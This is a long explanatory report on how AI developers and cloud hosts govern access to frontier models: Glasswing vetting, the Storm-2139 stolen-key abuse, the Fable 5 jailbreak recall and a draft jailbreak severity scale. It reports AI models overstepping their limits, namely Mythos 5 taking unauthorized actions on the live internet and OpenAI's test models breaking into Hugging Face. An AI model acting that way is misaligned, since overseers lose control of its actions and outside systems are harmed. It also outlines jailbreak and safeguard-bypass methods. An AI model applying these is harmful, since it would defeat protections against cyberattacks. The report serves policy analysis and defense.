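Anthropic says it developed the design with more than 100 customers. Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks, worked on it for months, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. They specified who should hold the data and the keys, what data the automated review could access, and when a person could look at it. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy the month before, as The Stack reported in September.

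This arrangement should work well when the customer is the victim. A bank wants to know if someone is using its keys to write malware, and its security team can find the source faster than Anthropic. It works less well if the customer's own managers are behind the misuse, or if the security team is too busy to follow up. Anthropic does not explain in its announcement what happens when a customer ignores a warning. The risk is smaller for large regulated companies with trained security staff, which is presumably why Anthropic limits eligibility.

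Anthropic planned to make the system broadly available in the fall of 2026, but in November AWS's manual still described customer-held storage on Bedrock as a plan. While they wait, eligible customers have temporary zero retention, so some of the largest users of Anthropic's models are not covered by the monitoring it considers necessary. When that exemption ends on Bedrock, AWS will keep 30 days of their traffic as well.

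### Storm-2139 and the stolen Azure keys

In July 2024, Microsoft noticed that someone was using several customers' access to Azure's OpenAI service to produce content that broke its rules. Criminals had stolen the customers' API keys, the codes that a company's software uses to identify itself to Azure.

According to Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, members of a group it calls Storm-2139 collected Azure keys that customers had left exposed on public websites and resold the access, with instructions for making forbidden material. Much of this material was sexual imagery, including fake intimate pictures of celebrities. One of the group's tools, de3u, let buyers create images with OpenAI's DALL-E model without writing code, and was meant to stop Azure from revising their prompts. Other software passed the requests on to Azure with a stolen key, so they appeared to come from the paying customer.

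In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unnamed defendants in a federal court in Virginia. The buyers and sellers of stolen access were not Microsoft's customers, so the company relied mostly on laws that apply without a contract. It sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans breaking the technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. It also brought claims under federal trademark and racketeering law, and under Virginia law for trespass and interference with its contracts.

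The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation. Microsoft also revoked the group's access and strengthened its safeguards. After the court unsealed the case in January 2025, members of the group started guessing which of them Microsoft had identified. Some published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers, and several suspected members emailed the lawyers to blame each other.

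In February 2025, Microsoft named four people in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam as the main developers of the tools. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It was preparing to refer the case to law enforcement in several countries.

The lawsuit disrupted the group, but it came about five months after Microsoft first noticed the misuse, and few companies have their own unit for pursuing criminals in court. The case also supports Anthropic's point about stolen credentials. A trustworthy customer's keys can still be stolen, and if that customer has zero data retention, investigators have much less evidence.

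### An earlier complaint about third-party safeguards

Storm-2139 stole its access, but most outside companies get theirs legitimately. In 2024, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that developers asked too little of these companies. It said in *AI Developers Fail To Shore Up Third-Party Safeguards, CAP Report Says* that developers and the companies deploying their models had "done little to shore up third-party safeguards".

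Anastasia Dodd and Megan Shahi reviewed the public policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta and found that, six months after the think tank first published its recommendations, none of the companies had adopted them. Dodd and Shahi's priorities were a way for end users to report problems, content safety tools, standardized transparency reports, and documentation to help deployers comply with the rules.

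Because the review covered only public policies, it could have missed requirements in private contracts. It also measured the companies against the think tank's own list, so a company could have improved its safeguards in other ways and still failed. But the "reasonable efforts" clause in Anthropic's 2024 terms for Google's cloud suggests that the basic complaint was fair.

Safety tools have changed the most since then. Anthropic's classifiers now come with the Fable models on every platform, and its retention rule applies even to companies that would have preferred to avoid it. Laws now require some documentation and transparency, especially in the European Union.

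Reporting by end users has changed less. Microsoft has a portal where people can report abuse of its AI services. But neither AWS's Responsible AI Policy nor the main text of Anthropic's terms for Bedrock requires customers to give their users a way to report problems. If the network engineer's assistant produced something dangerous, the engineer could tell the software company, but those terms would not clearly require the company to pass the report on.

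### What the clouds promise about models they did not build

Amazon and Microsoft each published a safety framework for their most advanced AI in February 2025. Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework covers models that Amazon develops and commits the company not to release one that crosses certain danger thresholds without suitable safeguards. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework centers on testing Microsoft's own most capable models during training and before release. Neither company makes a comparable public promise to test Claude independently before selling it, so customers mostly depend on Anthropic's assessment of whether the model is safe enough.

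The cloud providers' commitments on other companies' models mainly cover customer behavior, and on Bedrock the model's developer largely determines how closely AWS monitors customers. AWS writes that if a model does not require human review, "AWS will not review your content". A developer with strict requirements can therefore get much closer monitoring than one with none, even if their models are equally dangerous.

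Microsoft sets a more uniform minimum for monitoring the models it sells. The same process applies whether the model comes from OpenAI, xAI or Meta, and a customer needs Microsoft's approval to opt out of human review. This protects against misuse when a developer does not care how customers use its model. But Microsoft does not apply that process to Claude on Foundry and leaves the screening to Anthropic.

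## Choosing and supervising partners for restricted models: Project Glasswing

Cloud monitoring is designed for models that almost any paying customer can use. In April 2026, Anthropic considered one of its models too good at hacking to sell so widely, so it gave the model to companies it had chosen. It relied more on knowing who those companies were than on blocking their requests.

### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

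Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that is good at hacking because it is good at coding and reasoning. In a few weeks, Anthropic used it to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times. Quartz (2026) reported that the model could write a working attack on the first attempt in more than 83% of cases.

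Defenders need to find such flaws to fix them, but attackers can use the same findings to break in. Anthropic therefore decided not to release Mythos Preview generally. It wanted better safeguards first and planned to test them on a less dangerous Opus model.

Meanwhile, Anthropic wanted the makers of important software to get a head start. It expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

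### From fifty members to open applications

Project Glasswing began on April 7, 2026, with eleven named partners. Three of them, Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, also sell Claude on their clouds. The others were Apple, the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network and security companies Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

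On June 2, Anthropic announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare organizations. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). In August, Anthropic made the successor model, Mythos 5, more widely available to defenders, partly through security companies' products, as described in ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

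On October 6, Anthropic opened an expanded Cyber Verification Program with three levels of access and said Glasswing members would move to the highest. Its rules, set out in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), are much more detailed than anything it published about Glasswing:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, checking for flaws | Authorized break-in tests, writing attack tools | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
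| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the version for general sale, have the same weights, but Fable 5's classifiers block more, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. The newest pair, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, also share weights and differ in the same way, and their scores are close on tests where Fable's classifiers rarely intervene. On a test of scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

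A customer approved for Mythos gets the same model with different permissions. This lets Anthropic adjust access quickly, but a mistake in an account's settings could expose the restricted capabilities.

Anthropic's confidence in the blocks also changed quickly. On June 2, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. Fable 5 went on sale less than two weeks later.

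### The trusted users criterion

Under the "Trusted users" criterion in Anthropic's May 2025 safety policy, the company had to decide when it was appropriate to share a model with reduced safeguards and show that other controls would provide "equivalent levels of assurance". The suggested controls were vetting users, securing their access, monitoring them, keeping logs and preparing for incidents.

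The criterion did not bind Glasswing, because Anthropic had replaced the policy six weeks before the launch. Even the 2025 policy listed hacking only as a capability that Anthropic would keep assessing and for which it would consider tiered access. The criterion is still useful for judging the program, because it addresses the trade-off Glasswing makes between blocking fewer answers and controlling users more closely.

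**Vetting.** The published reasons for choosing Glasswing members mostly concern how much damage an attack on them could do. For most of the June group, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The potential damage is a good reason to help a company, but it does not show that the company can be trusted with the model. New members also had to meet security requirements, which Anthropic did not list.

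The current program requires more evidence. A company's own red team, which tests its employer's systems by attacking them, must document the company's security program and the team's own experience. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access "in collaboration with the US government", but does not explain whether existing Glasswing members have to pass that review when they move to this level.

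Defense Access is much easier to get. An individual researcher with a paid plan can apply with a government photo ID and a description of their work. In April, about 50 organizations could use Mythos Preview. By October, an individual could get a newer Mythos model, with tighter safeguards than a red team gets.

**Account security.** Defense Access requires organizations to use multi-factor login and replace API keys at least every seven days. If Azure customers had replaced their keys that often in 2024, the keys that Storm-2139 resold would have stopped working within a week. This level will stop allowing long-lived keys on December 15, 2026. The two higher levels also require background checks, devices controlled by the organization and limits on outgoing network traffic.

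Anthropic asks applicants to attest to these measures but does not describe any inspection. It can enforce some limits itself. For example, if an organization using Anthropic's own console exceeds its maximum number of users, all of its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit.

**Monitoring and logs.** The program requires data retention and, by default, human review of automated warnings. But organizations that are already exempt from retention for Fable or Mythos can use the program internally with no stored data.

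Anthropic says that Bedrock does not yet support the human review the program requires, so for now the program is available there only to organizations with a retention exemption. Presumably Anthropic means review that meets its own needs, since AWS staff already review some Fable traffic. The exempt customers get looser blocks and leave no stored record, which is hard to reconcile with "equivalent levels of assurance". Customer-held storage under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards should largely solve this problem once it is available.

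**Incident response.** Anthropic has published very little about incident response apart from customers' general duty to report a break-in. It has no public protocol for program members that covers who must call whom, how soon, or what evidence they must keep.

### Permitted uses, reporting and removal

Anthropic expected Glasswing partners to search their own software for flaws, test compiled programs without the source code, secure their devices and simulate attacks on their systems. Every level of the current program prohibits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion and election interference.

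By default, members may use the models only on their own organization's systems or for independent bug hunting that follows the rules for such research. A security firm needs separate approval to use the models for clients. In an approved managed service, the client receives finished work that the firm's staff have checked, and never prompts the model or sees its raw output. This avoids much of the difficulty with flow-down clauses, because the client has no access that it could misuse. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

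The rules on reporting flaws changed after a dispute. At first, partners had to keep their findings within Glasswing. According to Anthropic, partners had asked for confidentiality because they worried about exposing sensitive findings and becoming targets. But a company outside the program could be running the same software without knowing about the flaws.

In May, Anthropic began telling partners that they could share findings, tools and code with regulators, open-source maintainers and the public, as long as they followed responsible-disclosure standards. These standards generally mean allowing time for a fix before publishing details that would help an attacker. The following week, US Representative Josh Gottheimer wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that contracts should not stop anyone from warning others about urgent cyber risks, Quartz reported. The new terms leave sharing to the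 partner's discretion, so a partner can apparently still keep a finding to itself.

Anthropic also promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and which flaws partners had fixed. By June, partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and Anthropic considered the main bottleneck to be checking, disclosing and fixing them.

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a member's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Serving clients without approval is an explicit ground for removal.

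Several important terms are not public:

- the agreement that the original Glasswing partners signed
- the security requirements for the members who joined in June
- the full text of the Cyber Defender Partner Addendum, which security firms accept before serving clients
- any right Anthropic has to audit members
- the number of applicants or members it has rejected or removed

Anthropic (2026) reported in September that the malicious cyber operations it had studied from December 2025 through August 2026 used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and that it had found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos. This is encouraging, but the period ended before Anthropic widened access in October, and misuse by a customer whose data is not stored would be harder to find.

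### Access through a contractor

On April 21, two weeks after the launch, Bloomberg reported that a small group from a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the group supported its account with screenshots and a live demonstration, and Bloomberg's source said the group had not used the model for cybersecurity purposes. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no sign that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's environment. According to Fortune (2026), the group still had access when Bloomberg published its story.

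Anthropic's August risk report confirmed that outsiders had reached Mythos Preview. The Next Web reported that a few contractors at companies that label training data had gained access to models outside their assigned work. They could reach these models for several weeks, including Mythos Preview for about two weeks, without the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests. They did not obtain model weights or customer data.

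This is very likely the incident that Bloomberg described, because the month, the model, the contractor's environment and the two weeks all match. But Bloomberg's source said the people involved were forum members, one of whom worked for a contractor, while Anthropic described several contractors.

Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip, after its own monitoring and the contractor's had missed it. It contained the problem within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. According to Zvi, it also reviewed the logs and judged the risk to be low. Zvi was more concerned that someone might have used the model's answers to train a competing model.

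The incident also shows a limit of choosing partners carefully. Anthropic had selected about 50 organizations for Glasswing, but other companies had hired and vetted the people who labeled its data. Many of those companies could not have screened out people seeking weapons, even the less capable among those Anthropic worries about. Anthropic wrote that before April 2026, such a person could probably have gotten a job at one of these companies testing Anthropic's models.

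Besides closing the route, Anthropic fixed the separate gap in its biology classifiers on the human feedback platforms that month. The April 2026 cutoff suggests it also tightened contractor vetting, but the published accounts describe no new checks.

### How much access creates how much risk

Glasswing partners use restricted models for their own work, while outside testers look for dangers in the models. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) provides a framework for judging the risks of giving testers access. The study, written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Google supported the project.

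The study's matrix gives an indicative severity rating for each of seven security risks under each of six types of access, which range from querying a model to examining its internals, training data or computing infrastructure. The study also recommends technical, procedural and contractual protections, and assigns each to the developer, the evaluator or both.

The study covers evaluation companies and independent researchers, so its ratings do not directly apply to a bank or a government institute. But its seven risks are useful for comparing JPMorganChase, a Glasswing partner, with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards switched off. The comparison below assumes that both can only send queries, and its judgments are not RUSI's.

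| Risk | JPMorganChase | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Low: the bank does not hold the weights | Low, but much higher if AISI received the weights |
| Rebuilding its abilities from its answers | Possible: scanning a bank's code could produce many answers | Possible: answers without cyber blocks are especially valuable |
| Tampering with the model | Low | Low |
| Bypassing safeguards | Moderate: some blocks remain | High: AISI looks for working jailbreaks, which others could use |
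| Accidental exposure | High: the answers may reveal unfixed flaws in the bank's systems | High: test results may reveal dangerous methods |
| Stolen logins | High: an outsider could search for flaws in other companies' systems | High: an outsider would face no cyber blocks |
| Access that lasts too long | Moderate: the work is continuous and staff change | Lower if access ends with each test |

The bank most needs strict control over accounts and the list of discovered flaws. AISI needs the same protections, plus a secure place to run the model and a firm end date for its access.

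Sending queries is the shallowest kind of access in the matrix, but with Mythos it can still be dangerous, because a stolen answer may contain a working attack even if the thief learns nothing about how the model works. Hurel and colleagues treat weaponizing a model as a possible result of the other risks. None of their seven categories specifically describes a model that causes harm without a malicious user. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes such a case, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet during an AISI test.

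## The recall of Claude Fable 5 from every cloud in June 2026

Anthropic was willing to sell Fable 5 to the public because classifiers blocked the hacking abilities the model shares with Mythos 5. Three days after the release, the US government acted on Amazon's report that its researchers had bypassed those classifiers. Anthropic withdrew both models worldwide, and Fable 5 stayed offline for 18 days.

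### From release to shutdown

Fable 5 went on sale on June 9, 2026. A source close to Anthropic said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the company had told the government about the planned release several times and that officials had not objected. Before launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had joined Anthropic in trying to break the model's safeguards.

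Researchers at Amazon then found prompts that got Fable 5 to reveal information about software flaws that its safeguards should have blocked. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos, and he did so that day. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

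Accounts of what happened on Friday, June 12, conflict. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. Anthropic's side said the company got a call at 1 p.m., with no earlier warning, giving it 90 minutes to take down both models because of an unspecified national security threat.

At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get government approval before making Fable 5 or Mythos 5 available to anyone abroad, or to any foreign national anywhere. Lutnick warned of civil and criminal penalties. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m. This was the first time the US had used export controls to restrict an AI model, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

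### Why a rule about foreign nationals shut out everyone

Under the "deemed export" standard in US export controls, giving a controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it. The restrictions therefore applied to a Canadian engineer in Seattle as well as one in Toronto, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Cloud platforms made this harder because AWS sees only a software company's account, and even that company seldom has a reason to ask its users for proof of nationality. If Anthropic had left the model on for American companies, it would have broken the order as soon as one of their foreign employees used it.

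Lutnick addressed the order to Anthropic, but Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's customers also lost access because Anthropic disabled the models for everyone. Anthropic could itself stop the service on Foundry, but it presumably had to ask AWS to turn the model off on Bedrock. Customers kept access to Anthropic's other models, but anyone who had moved a product to Fable 5 had to switch back that night.

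The government found it easier to readmit a small group of known customers, and on June 26 it approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services the next day. Anthropic promised to restore access on the three clouds "as quickly as possible", and AWS announced that Fable 5 would also be available to Bedrock customers from July 1.

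The order's legal basis remained doubtful. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organization, thought the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". He told Herrera and Nolan that Lutnick had relied on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems, especially where users only send requests to a model over the internet. Companies still had to plan for another such order. A guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls based on users' nationality.

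### The case that the jailbreak was dangerous

The government published little of its reasoning. Lutnick gave no details of the security concern in the letter, and the administration described the source of the report only as a "highly credible trusted partner", according to CNAS. An official told Axios that the administration did not consider other companies' models national security threats because they did not surpass the level Mythos had set. The official said any model at that level would have to go through the administration so that the government could first strengthen its own defenses.

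On this view, even a small gap in Fable 5's safeguards was serious because of the model they restricted. Officials also objected to Anthropic's response. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused the company of a "lack of seriousness" and said the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

Amazon declined to discuss its conversations with officials. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, Jassy told Bessent that the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other developers, were a concern. Amazon gave its fullest public explanation on June 30, when AWS's security chief, Amy Herzog, published *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*. She wrote that the most important purpose of the safeguards was to keep adversaries from doing "deep vulnerability research" before companies and governments could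 protect themselves. She did not describe the jailbreak or rate its severity.

### The case that it was minor

On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic had seen the technique reveal only a few simple flaws, all already known.

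Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. In one case in Amazon's report, Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. All eight models Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce that demonstration.

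Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has advised the US government on export controls, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and largely agreed. In the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), she explained that the researchers had used flaws that were already public or that they had planted in code themselves. They reported no new flaw in real software. Moussouris argued that defenders need to use AI in this way, and that blocking it would make models worse at finding bugs and testing fixes.

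The comparison with other models is strong evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new. Because the flaws in the report were known or planted, the comparison doesn't show whether the same prompts would have led Fable 5 to flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic wrote that the technique exposed no such ability, but the tests it described covered only the flaws in the report.

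Anthropic also played down the exploit code. It described the jailbreak as involving only "routine defensive cybersecurity work", but in July it listed exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5's safeguards were meant to block. Under Anthropic's own rules, Fable 5 should probably have refused to write the code, even though defenders do write exploits to check that a repair works.

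The UK institute got past the safeguards before Amazon's researchers did. According to CNAS, Anthropic had disclosed in the model's documentation that the institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful behavior. Still, officials could have known before June 11 that the safeguards were imperfect, which suggests that something besides Amazon's jailbreak influenced their decision.

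There were several possible reasons for the recall. Fortune (2026) listed concern about unauthorized Chinese access among the reported motives. The Washington Post reported that the government had approved 111 organizations for Mythos and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Other accounts identified it as SK Telecom, which denied any link. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the two sides failed to agree on military uses of its models, and Anthropic was already in court over that decision.

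Judging by the published evidence, the jailbreak alone did not justify a worldwide recall. The government may have had better evidence that it kept secret, but Anthropic wrote on June 12 that officials had given the company only verbal evidence.

### The repair

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company wrote that the model may still provide some information in a very small fraction of cases, but too little to help an attacker.

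The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably innocent to reduce the chance of missing a dangerous one. It calls this a "safety margin" and had already made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In Anthropic's view, Amazon's researchers had only got the model to do things that fell within this margin. To block those things, Anthropic had to accept more false alarms for legitimate programmers.

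When the classifier blocks a request, the user sees a notice and Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. The user may still get similar help, since Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. But the switch addresses the government's main worry, because someone who tries the technique on a harder target now gets a weaker model.

Amazon's AI Red Team worked with Anthropic on the new protections. AWS wrote that the repaired model offered stronger reasoning in most areas without giving adversaries significant new abilities.

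The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing center, tested both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the department's own experts thought highly of safeguards that the department had treated as inadequate when it issued the export order.

Fable 5 also did well in an outside test in July. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers, measured how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards on Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The test came after the repair, so it does not show how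 well the original safeguards would have done.

### A common scale for jailbreaks

During the dispute, Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak was, whereas software security has the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) for rating flaws in programs. By June 18, the two sides were reportedly working on a deal that would restore access and include a joint method for judging jailbreaks. Anthropic then began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

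The early draft, which Anthropic published in July, covers only jailbreaks related to hacking. Its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

The table applies the four criteria to two invented cases. In the minor one, an unusually phrased prompt gets a model to point out a textbook flaw in a single web form, one that free scanning tools also find. In the severe one, a prompt posted on a public forum makes the model write working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many kinds of software.

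| Criterion | What it measures | Minor case | Severe case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the attacker gets beyond existing tools | Zero, so scoring stops here | 4, the maximum: even experts work much faster |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | Not scored | High: many kinds of software |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort a working attack takes | Not scored | High: one prompt is enough |
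| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get the technique | Not scored | Maximum: already public |
| **Level** | | **CJS-0** | **CJS-4** |

In similar examples of its own, Anthropic rated a public prompt that disables safety behavior across many offensive tasks as CJS-4 and an attack example from common tutorials as CJS-0, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*.

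The sum of the four scores sets a minimum level. Reviewers cannot lower it, but they can raise it, for example if the model reveals a critical new flaw in widely used software or if no repair is possible soon.

Capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in common logging software that was publicly disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw before any other tool could find it would have scored high, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

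Amazon's finding would also be CJS-0 if, as Anthropic says, weaker models could do everything in the report. The draft therefore turns Anthropic's main argument from June into a scoring rule. An official worried about what the technique might reveal next would probably have disputed the zero, and the draft names no one to settle such disputes. The rule also makes a developer's score depend on its competitors, because a jailbreak counts as less severe once a rival sells an equally capable model with weak safeguards.

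### Response times and later versions

Anthropic promised to begin deploying preliminary mitigations "immediately" for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks. It also promised that a team would monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. Researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through a program Anthropic opened on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws.

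Anthropic's announcement gave no deadline in hours or days for any severity level. AWS referred to Anthropic's "commitments and SLAs" (service-level agreements), which usually specify deadlines. If Anthropic has set any, it left them out of the announcement. The promise of immediate action applies only after someone has confirmed that a jailbreak is severe, and in June the two sides disagreed about whether the jailbreak was severe.

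Four days before Anthropic announced its criteria, CNAS proposed a different set for the US government: universality, depth, "unlocks" (how dangerous the resulting content is) and diffusion (how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique). Depth measures whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, a long conversation or an extended task by an AI agent. Anthropic's draft has no separate measure of depth, although a jailbreak that survives a long agent task could do much more damage than one that yields a single answer.

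Security practitioners had seen a similar effort before. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* called the draft significant because AI developers had reached a conclusion that software vulnerability specialists reached years earlier.

In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own CVSS-style system for rating jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope*). These criteria closely match three of Anthropic's four. The forum's members include OpenAI and Meta as well as the companies that Anthropic named as drafting partners, so the idea had gained wider support, but the system was still a proposal five months after the recall.

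### A host that is also an investor and a rival

Amazon had a large stake in the outcome. It had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and planned to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire.

The shutdown took a new product off Bedrock and threatened the value of Amazon's stake in Anthropic as the company prepared to list its shares, though it might also have helped Amazon's own models. Amazon supplies government agencies and is an obvious target for hackers, so it had good reasons to warn officials about a real danger.

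The known facts fit a sincere warning better than an attempt to hurt a competitor. Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, Jassy raised concerns about every leading developer, other companies made similar calls, and Amazon helped with the repair. But Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear why Amazon had tested the safeguards, whether the White House had asked for the tests, and when Amazon first contacted Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan thought Jassy almost certainly knew about the administration's tense relationship with Anthropic but may not have known how officials would react.

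Even a sincere report is hard to judge when it comes from a partner that is both an investor and a rival. Officials may trust it too much because the investor seems to be speaking against its own interest, while the developer may suspect its rival of exaggerating. Anthropic also had a conflict of interest, because it was assessing a flaw in its newest product shortly after raising money at a valuation of $965 billion. The report needed a quick check by someone with no stake in either company. CAISI's favorable view of the safeguards became public only on the day the controls ended.

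### Would an agreed reporting channel have helped?

Amazon already had ways to reach Anthropic, and it apparently contacted the company directly. Both companies belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, which had announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. Anthropic also ran a bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to report problems, but the program was for universal jailbreaks and would have been a poor fit for a narrow one.

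The companies do not appear to have had an agreed procedure for the next few days. This was a general problem. Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, described its experience in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. FAR.AI had personal contacts at many developers, but found that they still disputed the severity of its findings, set their own timetables for repairs and did not guarantee that they would act.

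A useful agreement would have set a deadline for testing the technique on other models, named an independent tester, and specified what Anthropic had to block in the meantime. The testing could be quick, since Anthropic had already established by the evening of June 12 that GPT-5.5 could do what the report showed. With a two-day deadline and CAISI checking the result, officials might have had an independent answer before Lutnick sent the letter. Temporarily blocking the affected requests would also have addressed officials' complaint that Anthropic neither fixed the problem nor paused access.

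An agreed channel may not have been enough. Anthropic told officials on June 12 that other models could do the same, but did not persuade them. The National Security Agency reportedly wanted export controls anyway, and Amazon was one of at least six companies that called. Such a channel would probably have narrowed or delayed the order, but it could not have repaired the relationship between Anthropic and the administration.

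Such an agreement also should not stop a partner from warning the government. A host that finds a dangerous flaw may be the only outsider who knows about it, so a secrecy clause would leave the developer to judge its own product. A better agreement would specify when officials get the report and have the developer's response sent with it.

CNAS recommended that CAISI and the National Security Agency run a permanent process to receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce each one, test it on models from across the industry and match the government's response to the risk. Anthropic has since promised to give designated agencies expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to notify those agencies promptly of significant jailbreaks. These promises improve communication between Anthropic and the government, but they set no deadline for Anthropic to answer a report from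 a partner such as Amazon.

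## When a test reaches other companies' systems: the incidents of 2026

When Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, Amazon knew which developer to contact. The next month, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's models were responsible, but OpenAI didn't learn this until four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. By the end of September, Anthropic, Meta and Google had also confirmed that models being tested had entered real outside systems.

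### How OpenAI's test reached Hugging Face

OpenAI ran the test itself using ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release caused most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had switched off the classifiers that normally block high-risk hacking to measure the models' full abilities.

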